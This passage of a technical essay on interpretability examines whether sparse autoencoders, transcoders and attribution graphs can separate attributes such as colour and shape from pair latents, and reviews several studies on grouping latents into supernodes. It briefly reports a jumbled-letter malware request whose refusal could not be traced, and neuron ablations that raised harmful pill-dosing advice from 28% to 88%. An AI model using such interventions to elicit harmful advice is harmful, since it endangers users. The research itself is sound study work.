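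The more modest version is convincing, although readable latents contribute less to the recovery than they might seem to. In the four-picture example, the labels come from the pictures, so an analyst could fill in the whole table by showing the network each picture and calculating **e** · **x**, without decomposing the layer. A language model is harder to study because nobody has a complete set of matched inputs for most of its features, and around a hundred transcoder latents may be active on a single token. There, readable latents can suggest which inputs to compare and help separate the relevant contributions from the rest.

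The labels still need checking. Ameisen and colleagues labelled latents from text that activated them, and they thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5 when it actually represented "6 plus 9". They noticed the mistake when they plotted the latent's activity for all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. An analyst can check a supposed "red" latent the same way, by testing it on every combination of colour and shape, but this is practical only when the combinations can be listed.

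The critics are therefore right that the recovery argument does not justify a dictionary trained on one layer, because the information that separates colour from shape comes from the downstream weights. Such a dictionary may still be a useful starting point. The critics' argument also raises a problem for attribution graphs, because most of the downstream features in a graph are themselves latents selected partly by a sparsity penalty. A transcoder in the next layer may have learned pairs too, in which case the graph will connect one "red square" latent to another and contain no feature that responds to colour alone. The analyst then has to follow the attributions to a target that no dictionary selected, such as the network's output for the word "red".

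## Conditions under which the separation works

Colour and shape are easy to separate in the four-picture example because the analyst has all four pictures, the latents reconstruct the layer exactly, every effect is linear, and the downstream features include one that reads colour and one that reads shape. Real networks meet none of these conditions fully, and each shortfall leads to a different mistake.

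### Enough combinations

With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the table of attributions to one downstream feature has 10,000 entries. If the effects of colour and shape add, 199 numbers determine the whole table: a mean, 99 independent colour effects and 99 independent shape effects. For two attributes with *m* values each, the count is 2*m* − 1.

With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 199 pairs can be enough to separate colour from shape, but only if they connect all the colours and shapes. An analyst can compare red with blue if both occur with squares. The comparison can also go through green, if red and green both occur with squares and green and blue both occur with circles. If half the colours occur only with half the shapes, and the other colours only with the other shapes, an analyst can have 5,000 pairs and still be unable to compare colours across the two halves. An analyst who draws pairs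 at random needs about 800 for a 95% chance of connecting everything.

With exactly 199 connected pairs, an additive table fits perfectly whether or not the feature adds colour and shape. For example, the threshold detector for red squares outputs 0.5 for a red square and 0 for a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. An additive table fitted to the first three pictures predicts 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the blue circle, and we can detect this error only by checking the detector's output for that fourth picture.

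Each further pair tests additivity in one place, and the full table can contain 9,801 independent interactions. If 1% of the pairs were exceptions, 300 extra pairs drawn at random would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The choice of the original 199 pairs also matters. Suppose they consist of red with every shape and square with every colour, and the downstream feature treats only red squares specially. All 9,801 predictions then rely on the red square and are wrong by the same amount, which suggests that the red square is the exception. With only two colours and two shapes, the single available contrast cannot distinguish a detector for red squares from an equally strong detector for blue circles.

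### Latents without gaps

Absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, leaves gaps in the table. Suppose the dictionary for the two-number code has latents for red, blue, square and circle, plus one for red squares that has absorbed both red and square. An analyst studying the colour reader follows only the latents labelled "red" and "blue". Their attributions are 1 for the red circle, −1 for both blue pictures and 0 for the red square, because the "red" latent stays off for red squares. The contrast is −1, and the colour reader seems to respond to red circles but not to red squares.

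Adding up the attributions of all active latents recovers the missing 1, which comes from the red-square latent. But in a real picture, the total also includes attributions from latents for the background, the lighting and much else, so the analyst has to know which latents carry colour. The labels may not make this clear.

Ameisen and colleagues found gaps like these when they looked for a latent that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with this word, but no latent was active on all twelve. Latents also seemed more specialised in larger transcoders, so a larger dictionary may reduce reconstruction error but make the table harder to fill in.

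Adding an adjective to a noun has a similar effect. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" as well as some for "yellow". They wrote 200 sequences of prompts, each starting with a bare noun ("This is a shovel.") and adding up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun switched off when adjectives came before it, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

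SAEs can keep the latents for both parts of a combination under simpler conditions. When Bolik and colleagues trained sufficiently wide SAEs on artificial activations made by adding up known features, the latents for a combination were close to the union of the latents for its parts. A TopK SAE cannot do this in general, because it has a fixed number of active latents and must drop one for each that it adds.

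Absorption could explain the losses in language models if a latent for yellow shovels replaced the one for shovels. However, Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions is enough to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents were active in earlier layers. On the noun itself, about 80% of these had pre-activations that were near zero rather than strongly negative. Examining several layers may therefore recover some of what is missing at one.

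The measure treats latents as either on or off, so losing a barely active latent counts as much as losing a strong one. Each added adjective also moves the noun to a later position, which could change some latents by itself. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much the total attribution changes. But it is a good reason not to treat the disappearance of one "shovel" latent between descriptions as a fact about the network.

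### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary can reconstruct most of a layer and still omit the part that a downstream feature reads. Suppose we add a third neuron to the two-number code, and this neuron outputs 0.2 for a red square and 0 otherwise. The interaction component then accounts for only about 0.1% of the layer's variance. An SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained could easily omit this neuron, but a pair reader with a weight of 5 on it receives an input of 1 from it for red squares.

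In the attribution graph, the pair reader's whole input would then come from an error node. The named latents contribute nothing to the reader in any of the four pictures, so the reader would seem to use neither colour nor shape. Including the error node's contributions makes the table correct again (1, 0, 0, 0). But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph still cannot show how the network combined red and square.

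Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the errors matter. The completeness score is the share of input to influential nodes that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score counts only paths to the output that start at the prompt rather than at an error. On one example prompt, their cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, which each write to a single layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two designs explain similar shares of each step, but ordinary transcoders usually need more steps, so errors have more chances to enter.

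A dictionary's reconstruction errors can be much worse on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with jumbled letters and capitals, almost all the nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused. This makes coverage harder, because completing the table often requires unusual combinations, which a dictionary is likely to reconstruct badly.

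### Effects that do not simply add

The recovery argument holds only if the downstream feature applies the same weights to all four pictures, and attention can break this condition. Suppose an attention head attends to squares and copies their colour to a later token. A feature at that token receives 1 for a red square, −1 for a blue square and 0 for either circle, so the contrast is 2. The graph for the red square freezes the attention pattern, and the feature has an edge of 1 from red and none from square. An analyst who applied these frozen weights to all four pictures would get 1 for both red pictures and −1 for both blue ones, the same values as for a feature that reads only colour.

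Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents for text following the letter B, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They considered their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Methods for explaining attention patterns can supply some of the missing information.

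Normalisation can create an interaction between attributes that a layer stores separately. Suppose the colour number is 3 for red and 1 for blue, and the shape number is 4 for a square and 0 for a circle. If the network divides each activation vector by its length, a colour reader receives 0.6 for the red square, 1 for the red circle, 0.24 for the blue square and 1 for the blue circle. The contrast is now 0.36, up from zero before the division. The graph for each picture treats the length of that picture's vector as fixed, so no single graph shows that shape affects the colour reader.

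In both cases, the analyst can run the unmodified network on all four pictures and record the feature's pre-activation. Relying on the frozen model is riskier the more layers the effect passes through. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the frozen and original models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. They suspect the frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

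Even if the next layer responds linearly, the model's output may not. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of single SAE latents on the output add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token and removed 384 random subsets of them, one subset at a time, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the reconstruction error. After each removal, they ran the remaining layers and recorded a result such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted a sum of 16 separate effects to 256 of these results and used it to predict the other 128.

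The sums worked well. Across six tasks in each of three language models, the median share of variance they did not predict was between 1.5% and 8.2%. That share would be zero if the rest of the network responded linearly to these changes. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 cases and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

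The unpredicted share can be small even when the output depends on a conjunction such as "red square". If we remove only the red and square latents, in every combination, a detector that requires both has an unpredicted share of one third. Suppose instead that 14 other latents each add 0.5 to the output, and the detector adds 0.5 when red and square are both present. The interaction then accounts for 1.7% of the variance, near the bottom of the measured range.

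Effects from earlier layers were usually less additive, because more layers followed. On a factual-recall task in Mistral 7B, the unpredicted share was 27% at layer 8 and 5.5% at layer 24. Steering was even less predictable. Ma and colleagues added 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance unpredicted, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%.

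Ma and colleagues also rotated the 16 contributions at random, keeping their total the same, and repeated the test. The original latents' effects were closer to additive in all 18 cases. The gap was large for verb agreement in Mistral 7B (2.2% unpredicted, compared with 12% after rotation) but tiny in a few other cases. This is some evidence that SAE directions match the directions later layers use. But part of the gap could arise because one latent dominates. Switching one latent on and off produces only two results, which a sum always fits, while rotation spreads that latent's effect over all the coordinates.

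The rotations are also a weak substitute for comparing pairs with attributes. In a dictionary of pairs, a red square activates one latent, so removing latents cannot reveal an interaction between its colour and its shape. Additive effects therefore don't show that a dictionary has divided the features correctly.

### Latents that switch on and off

Even when the edges of an attribution graph predict pre-activations well, it is hard to tell which latents of a TopK SAE will be active, because that depends on how their pre-activations rank against each other. Suppose an SAE keeps the two largest pre-activations, and a picture gives 1.0 for "red", 0.9 for "square" and 0.8 for "bright". Lowering the pre-activation of "square" by 0.2 puts it below "bright", so the activation of "square" drops from 0.9 to 0 and that of "bright" rises from 0 to 0.8. An attribution graph that assumes the same latents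 stay active predicts only a drop of 0.2 in "square".

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia, a family of small language models. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer.

Li divided the size of the error in the predicted activations by the size of the true change, so that predicting no change scores 1. On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error of the usual graph was 0.739. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the pre-activation of every latent, active or not, and then selects the largest again. Its error was 0.121. With a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose activations rise from zero without a jump, the usual graph had an error of only 0.075. The TopK rule therefore caused most of the usual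 graph's error.

Predicting activations more accurately did not improve predictions of the model's behaviour, at least on the one task Li tried. Li wrote each graph's predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the usual graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. When one latent replaces another, the decoder swaps two whole directions even if the network's activation vector has hardly moved. A change in the reconstruction error normally cancels the excess change, but Li's test held that error fixed. Much of the switching therefore seems to come from the dictionary rather than the network.

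These results are another reason to fill the colour-shape table with pre-activations instead of activations, and to measure rather than predict when there are few cases to check. Li reran the relevant part of the model for 48 interventions in 2.9 milliseconds on a GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds.

### Weights that are nearly zero

A feature that reads only colour should receive nothing from "square", but real weights are rarely exactly zero. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions of length one typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. If a hundred unrelated latents are active with a strength of 1, their contributions to the colour reader partly cancel and typically total about 0.16. The contrast combines four such totals, so its error is about 0.32. A pair reader with a true contrast of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from this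 error, and a colour reader could easily seem to have a small interaction.

Averaging over 100 pictures of each kind would reduce the error to about 0.03 if the unrelated latents varied independently of colour and shape. In photographs they often don't, and averaging would not remove the resulting error. For example, red octagons tend to appear beside roads, so latents for roads would consistently contribute to the red-octagon entry. The analyst needs pictures in which the background varies independently of colour and shape, and can shuffle the colour and shape labels to see how large a contrast arises by chance.

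Some of these small effects are real but unimportant. Interference changes the pre-activation in the network, but a threshold may then block any further effect. A contrast that differs reliably from zero therefore matters only if it is large enough to change what the feature does.

### Downstream features that are themselves pairs

Even if all these conditions hold, the next layer's dictionary may have learned pairs too, leaving no latent that responds to red alone.

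A reader raised this problem in response to *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research that discusses the four coloured shapes. The reader asked why transcoders would be more likely than SAEs to find the product representation if several layers allow both it and the composed one. The same question applies to crosscoders, which are sparse models trained on several layers together. The post's writers agreed that ordinary transcoders and crosscoders have similar problems to SAEs, but thought that using information from several layers was a step in the right direction.

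To see what goes wrong, suppose a layer only copies colour and shape to the next one. The four attributes have directions at right angles, and the dictionaries on both sides contain pairs. On the first side, the red-square latent has an activation of 1 and the decoder direction **v**_R + **v**_S. On the second side, the red-square latent has the encoder weights **v**_R + **v**_S and a bias of −1. The virtual weight between two latents is then 1 if they share a colour, plus 1 if they share a shape:

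| To / from | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every row of weights has the entries 2, 1, 1 and 0 in some order. With the bias added, each downstream latent has a pre-activation of 1 for its own pair and 0 or less for the others, so it fires for that pair alone. A latent that read only colour would have equal weights from the two red latents and equal weights from the two blue ones, and no row has this pattern. The graph for a red square contains a single edge, from the upstream "red square" latent to the downstream one. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the network passes pairs from layer to layer, when it passes only colour and shape.

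The matrix as a whole is more informative than its rows. Multiplying it by the colour pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (2, 2, −2, −2), the same pattern doubled. The shape pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) also doubles, the uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes four times as large, and the interaction pattern (1, −1, −1, 1) becomes zero. Patterns that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues here are 4, 2, 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue means that no downstream latent's pre-activation depends on the interaction.

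The analyst can therefore discover that only three numbers pass between the layers, although both dictionaries have four pair latents and neither has a latent for red. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, each dictionary has 10,000 pair latents, but the matrix has only 199 nonzero eigenvalues. If each pair instead had its own direction and the layer copied those directions, the matrix would be the identity matrix. All 10,000 eigenvalues would be 1, and the interactions would pass through at full strength.

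The pattern should also remain detectable under moderate interference. If every weight in the larger matrix had an independent error of about 0.1, the errors alone could produce scaling factors of up to about 20, compared with 100 for colour and shape. Two real dictionaries would rarely have matching latents, so an analyst would use singular values, which generalise scaling factors to any matrix. Finding and correctly labelling enough of the pair latents is a harder requirement to meet.

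A zero eigenvalue can mean that an interaction is absent from the first layer, not just unused by the next. In the copying example, the contrast between the source latents' decoder directions is already zero, so no linear reader could respond to the interaction pattern. Suppose the first layer also has a fifth direction, **u**, with a value of +1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two pairs, and the next layer does not copy it. The weights stay the same, but the contrast between the source directions is now 4**u**. In this case, the zero eigenvalue does mean that the first layer represents the interaction and the next layer does not use it.

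The eigenvalues also don't distinguish colour and shape from mixtures of the two. Because the matrix doubles both patterns, it also doubles any mixture of them, including (1, 0, 0, −1), which compares red squares with blue circles, and (0, 1, −1, 0), which compares red circles with blue squares. The matrix is equally consistent with a network that passes on these two comparisons and one that passes on colour and shape. If the layer copied colour at twice the strength of shape, the eigenvalues for colour and shape would be 4 and 2. Having different numbers of colours and shapes would also make the eigenvalues differ.

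The thresholds create a more serious ambiguity. Suppose the next layer does contain four neurons that each detect one pair. A transcoder that imitated them could have the same encoder weights and biases as the pair latents in the copying example, and therefore the same matrix. The two transcoders would differ in their decoder directions. In the copying example, each decoder direction is the sum of a colour and a shape, so the contrast between them is zero. Real detectors can each write a separate direction, which makes the contrast non-zero. Whether the network uses this contrast depends on the layer after that, where the analyst faces the same question again.

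The regress stops at the network's output, where the analyst can establish that the word "red" depends on colour and not on shape. This does not show how the network produced that output. It might have formed all four colour-shape pairs in a middle layer and then added the two red ones together. In that case, removing red from the middle layer would mean removing both red pairs.

Another option is to choose the dictionaries for several layers together and penalise both active latents and the connections between latents. In the copying example, a strong enough penalty on connections would favour attributes, which need four non-zero weights, over pairs, which need 12. If the layer copied a separate direction for each pair, the penalty would not count against pairs. Such a penalty may be hard to apply. In the discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a researcher described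 optimising attributions for sparsity as very brittle, but cautioned that this experience came from a different kind of training. The post expressed doubt that any public method could yet handle all of its counterexamples.

| Condition | Test | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Connected combinations | Link all colours and shapes through shared pairs, then predict further pairs | Colour and shape effects remain mixed, or an interaction goes unnoticed |
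| Latents without gaps | Compare the labelled latents with the total over all active latents | A colour reader seems to ignore red squares |
| Small reconstruction error | Measure the share of the feature's input that comes from error nodes | The graph omits the attribute or pair that matters |
| Linear paths | Run the unmodified network on every combination | Effects through attention or normalisation disappear |
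| Stable selection | Compare pre-activations, including those of inactive latents | A small change looks like one latent replacing another |
| Low interference | Vary the background and shuffle the labels | A zero looks like an interaction, or noise hides a real one |
| Correctly divided downstream features | Analyse the whole weight matrix and follow effects to the output | Every latent seems to read pairs |

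## Grouping features by their downstream effects in real models

When "red square" and "red circle" contribute the same amount to a downstream feature that reads colour, an analyst can merge the two latents into one node labelled "red". Interpretability researchers call this a supernode, meaning a group of latents or neurons that differ in detail but play the same role in the graph. A supernode's contribution is the sum of its active members' contributions. In the two-number code, the "red" supernode contributes 1 to the colour reader whichever red object the picture shows, as a separate red latent would.

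The merger is right only for that downstream feature. For a downstream feature that responds to shape, "red square" acts like "blue square", and "red circle" like "blue circle". A grouping that assigns each latent to a single supernode can therefore recover colour or shape from a dictionary of pairs, but not both. An analyst who wants both needs overlapping groups, or a separate grouping for each downstream feature.

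### Grouping by hand

Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar latents by hand to simplify their graphs. In one example, a model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The simplified graph has a box of latents for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each box feeds another box whose latents promote that word's first letter in the right position, and these second boxes feed a "say DAG" latent. They named some boxes after what activates the latents and others after what the latents make the model output.

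People who group latents this way mainly look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and the output words it directly promotes or suppresses. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, argue that both kinds of evidence miss distant effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to an output word was at an earlier token. Grouping by hand is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite an estimate of one to two hours for a full graph.

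Addition shows how merging can hide the steps a network takes. Ameisen and colleagues found "6 plus 9" latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fire when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. In this case, the network does compute with pairs.

Suppose a downstream feature is 1 when the sum of two numbers ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Its values form a table with ten rows for the first number's final digit and ten columns for the second's. Every row and column contains exactly one 1, so the average is 0.1 for every digit, and all the variation comes from the interaction between the two digits. An analyst who averaged over all the problems where one number ends in 6 would wrongly conclude that the 6 makes no difference.

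Latents for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" both promote answers that end in 5, so an analyst who grouped by output would put them in one supernode. The label "ends in 5" would correctly describe their effect but hide that the network produced it by detecting particular pairs. Grouping "red square" with "red circle" carries the same risk if the network detects the two separately and combines them only later.

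### Attribution profiles

Arora and colleagues replaced the manual work with an algorithm that uses effects on the output directly. They applied it to raw neurons, but it would also work on latents. For each prompt, the algorithm adds up the scores of the five most likely next tokens and keeps the neurons whose attribution to this total is at least a set share of it (0.5% by default).

It then describes every remaining neuron by two lists of numbers. The input attribution measures how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt. The output contribution measures how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token. Together, the two lists form the neuron's attribution profile on that prompt.

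To compare two neurons on a prompt, the algorithm takes the cosine similarity *a* of their input attributions and the cosine similarity *o* of their output contributions, and sets either to zero if it is negative. It combines them with a harmonic mean:

*s* = 2*ao* / (*a* + *o*)

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. With *a* = 0.9 and *o* = 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but *s* is 0.18. The final similarity of two neurons is the average of *s* over all prompts in which both appear, or zero if there are none. Spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups with strong internal links, then sorts the neurons into however many supernodes the analyst chooses.

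Setting negative similarities to zero keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. Two neurons may respond to the word "Dallas" in the same way while one raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it. If they shared a supernode, switching it off would remove both effects, and the analyst might see almost no change. In tests on questions about state capitals, the algorithm almost never put such neurons together. With 64 clusters, none of the pairs inside a cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% for *k*-means, a simpler clustering method, on the same profiles. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and values near 0 mean overlapping ones.

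Giving neurons that never appear together a similarity of zero causes trouble for a dictionary of pairs. Suppose a language model receives four prompts that each name one object, such as "a red square", and each pair latent depends equally on its two words and raises the scores of both. The latents for "red square" and "red circle" are never active on the same prompt, so their similarity is zero even though both raise the score of "red". An analyst has to merge these latents to recover "red".

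Spectral clustering can still join "red square" and "red circle" through a third latent. If the next layer has a latent for red alone, its input and output similarities with each of them are both 0.71, so *s* is 0.71. But a latent for square alone links "red square" to "blue square" just as strongly. The four pair latents and four attribute latents form a ring with equal links, and the algorithm could as easily divide it into squares and circles as into reds and blues.

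Comparing output contributions across prompts would avoid this problem. If the only outputs were "red" and "blue", "red square" and "red circle" would have an output similarity of 1, while "red square" would match "blue square" if the only outputs were "square" and "circle". The problem may also be milder for raw neurons, since one neuron can be active in many prompts.

### What the profile clusters did

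Llama 3.1 8B gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues set the neurons in each cluster to zero, one cluster at a time. Most clusters had little effect, but switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

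The cluster most relevant to attribute structure promotes the first token of a capital's name. Switching it off made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, and "California" with a probability of 87.1% on a prompt whose correct answer is Sacramento. The model apparently represents the state separately from the request for its capital, and it uses the same neurons for that request with at least two states. This resembles a colour feature that works for several shapes. However, the experimenters did not start from units for combinations such as "capital of Texas", so the algorithm had no pairs to separate.

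The labels are less reliable than the clusters. In a second model, Qwen3 32B, one cluster was labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", but switching it off lowered the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%. Arora and colleagues treat it as a broad group for capitals, which fits this result much better than the label.

They also used the method on a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to tell a user to take several leftover pills at once. By their measure, 28% of the responses were harmful. Switching off a 13-neuron cluster that responds to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling a cluster triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. The share of incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21% and 13%, respectively. These are large effects for such small sets of neurons. They show that a cluster affects the behaviour, but don't establish that it corresponds to a single attribute.

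The addition experiment is closer to the coloured shapes because it covers a complete grid, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 256 clusters. For 18 + 24, they found one cluster active for sums near 40 or 140 and another active for even sums. A sum is even when both numbers are even or both are odd. The even-sum cluster therefore has the same pattern as a feature for "red square or blue circle", so it cannot be a plain sum of separate features for the two numbers' parity.

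When the experimenters switched off the cluster for even sums, the model gave the odd answers some probability, 2.8% for 41 and 1.5% for 43, which fits the cluster's label. But 42 was still the most likely answer at 81.2%, and switching off or doubling any single cluster never changed the top answer. The model may have other ways of computing the answer, so the clusters describe properties of the sum better than they explain how the model computes it.

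### Grouping by behaviour across prompts

Another approach groups latents by what activates them on several related prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, start from the graph for one prompt, such as the question about Dallas. They use a language model to write four or five probe prompts about the same concepts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA, is Dallas", and record where the activation of each latent in the graph peaks on every probe.

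Fixed rules assign each latent one of four roles. A latent may respond to the same word every time, to related words, or diffusely to the whole prompt, or it may peak on a grammatical word just before a concept and seem to promote that concept. For example, one latent peaked on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a detector for that word. Across the probes it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so it was named "Say (capital)" under the rules. Latents with the same role and name form a supernode.

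For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes. The grouped latents carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for a published manual grouping that used only 21 latents.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping one state for another. They suppressed the latents for the original city, state and capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, or 38 when people had grouped the target latents. Random latents, matched for number and layer, never produced this change. High-influence latents chosen without regard to their labels did so in at most six cases. Across all pairs of states, the swaps succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random latents and 4.2% for high-influence ones.

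These controls rule out the possibility that any large enough change would have worked, but they do not show that the latents for "Texas" act as a separate part. For each swap, the experimenters tried the latents for the city, the state, the capital and every combination of these, searched for a suitable strength, and counted the best result. Using all three was best in only 15% of cases. A swap that succeeds by amplifying latents for "Austin" changes the answer directly, so it provides little evidence about the step before it.

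The success rate for other kinds of question varied widely. It was 77.8% for book authors, but only 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

### Grouping from descriptions

The simplest method leaves the grouping to a language model. For each latent, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five texts that activate it and the output words it most promotes and suppresses, then asked for a short description. GPT-5 mini then sorted the descriptions into named groups, starting with the 50 most influential latents. A final pass merged groups with equivalent meanings and moved latents that seemed out of place. Processing a small graph this way cost about five cents.

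The method produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" for Dallas, on 97 of 100 questions about capitals. In two of the other three cases, the graph contained suitable latents but GPT-5 mini did not group them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

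The interventions are better evidence than the count of 97. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the original question and the model's most likely answers along with the grouping task, and its training surely covered the fact that Dallas is in Texas. They told it to take names from the descriptions rather than the question, but its grouping could still have been biased towards latents that fitted the expected step. Running the grouping without the question, or with descriptions from another prompt's graph, would show how much this knowledge contributed.

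Descriptions were of limited use for addition. In about 200 graphs for sums, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 supernodes, but a second language model judged that only 12 named an arithmetic mechanism. Most were groups such as "digit tokens" or "plus sign". The groups still scored well on tests of interpretability. Given a group's description, a language model could pick its member from ten candidates 87% of the time. On 15 earlier graphs, the score was 93% for the method's groups and 67% for groups made by people.

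These tests measure whether the members of a group resemble one another. A group of latents that all concern digits passes easily, even if one detects "6 plus 9" and another detects only a 6. Similarly, a supernode called "coloured shapes" could contain all four pair latents and score very well without distinguishing colour from shape.

All three automated methods begin with an attribution graph, so downstream effects determine which units are available to group. After that, they use different evidence:

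| Method | Evidence for putting units together | Use of downstream effects in grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Contributions from input tokens and to likely outputs | Traced effects on output scores |
| Birardi and Paulo | Activations on related prompts | None |
| Patel and colleagues | Descriptions of activating texts and promoted words | Directly promoted or suppressed output words only |

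The last two methods can show that two latents respond to similar things, but not that they affect a particular later feature in the same way. A latent for red squares and one for blue squares may look equally similar to "red circle" or more similar to each other, depending on the texts and the wording of the descriptions. Attribution profiles do contain information about effects on later features, although the published similarity measure discards it for latents that never fire together.

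### Tracing red through an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied colour and position directly. They built attribution graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. Its early layers process text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained transcoders for 16 layers of both streams and grouped latents that fired on the same tokens into small sets.

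One latent in the image stream fires on red regions whatever the object. Its graph contains three kinds of text latents that contribute to it: latents for the word "red", for related colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red. The dictionary already had a latent for the attribute, so the analysts did not have to recover "red" from "red house" and "red car".

The researchers compared the graphs of a red latent on two prompts. The first was for a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, and the second swapped the positions of the house and car. A text latent for "left" contributed to the red latent on the first prompt, and one for "right" contributed on the second. The graph therefore changed with the position specified for the red object.

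To test the effect on the image, Mazur and colleagues changed the position latents on 16 prompts with the red object on the left, using five random starting points for each. People judged the images without knowing which change had produced them. Multiplying the "right" latent by 10 and the "left" latent by −10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images. Changing the "left" latent alone did so in 39%. The opposite change to both latents left the arrangement unchanged in 97.5% of images, as expected from the graph, because the object was already on the left. The usable range was narrow, and tripling the strength of the two-latent change made 59 of 80 images unrecognisable.

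These results are strong evidence that the text latents help control position, but weaker evidence about colour, because the house is red and the car is blue in both prompts. The position latent may have entered the graph because of where the house was, rather than where the red object was. A prompt with a blue house on the left and a red car on the right would separate these explanations. The interventions do not distinguish them, because people judged the finished image and nobody measured whether "left" and "right" changed the red latent.

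The graphs also suggested why the model often gets the colour wrong when a prompt asks for an unusual one. With the prompt "a white stop sign on the road", text latents for red on the words "stop sign" pushed the red image latent up more strongly than latents for white pushed it down. Mazur and colleagues tested eight prompts of this sort, and 36.2% of the images had the requested colour without any change to the model. The share rose to 56.2% when they suppressed the red image latent alone, and to 82.1% when they also suppressed three text latents from the graph.

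In a comparison that many such studies omit, they kept the number of latents at four and chose the three companions in other ways. Companions that tended to fire with the red latent gave the requested colour in 76.7% of images, which was not significantly worse than companions chosen using the graph. The graph-based companions destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images rather than 21.7%, but when a vision-language model labelled the same images, the difference was much smaller and not significant. On this task, downstream information gave at most a modest advantage over activations alone.

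When a prompt asked for a blue strawberry, the same change destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the colour helps make the object recognisable. If so, the latents for things that are usually red represent a link between red and strawberries, and removing them removes more than a colour. A supernode called "red" that included these latents would work well for a stop sign but badly for a strawberry.

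Weak edges in the graphs predicted the effects of interventions less well. For a prompt with a red apple and a blue cup, a few text latents for red contributed to the blue image latent, but 10 to 100 times more weakly than the main ones. Amplifying such latents on 16 similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. The latents clearly affect colour, but mostly outside the object whose graph contained them.

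### Missing ground truth

These studies show readable groups of features, many of which change the output as their labels predict. None of them shows attributes recovered from pair latents where the correct answer was known beforehand. The capitals experiments come closest, but they vary the city and always ask for the capital. To calculate an interaction between the state and the request, an analyst would also have to vary the request, for example by asking for the largest city in both Texas and California.

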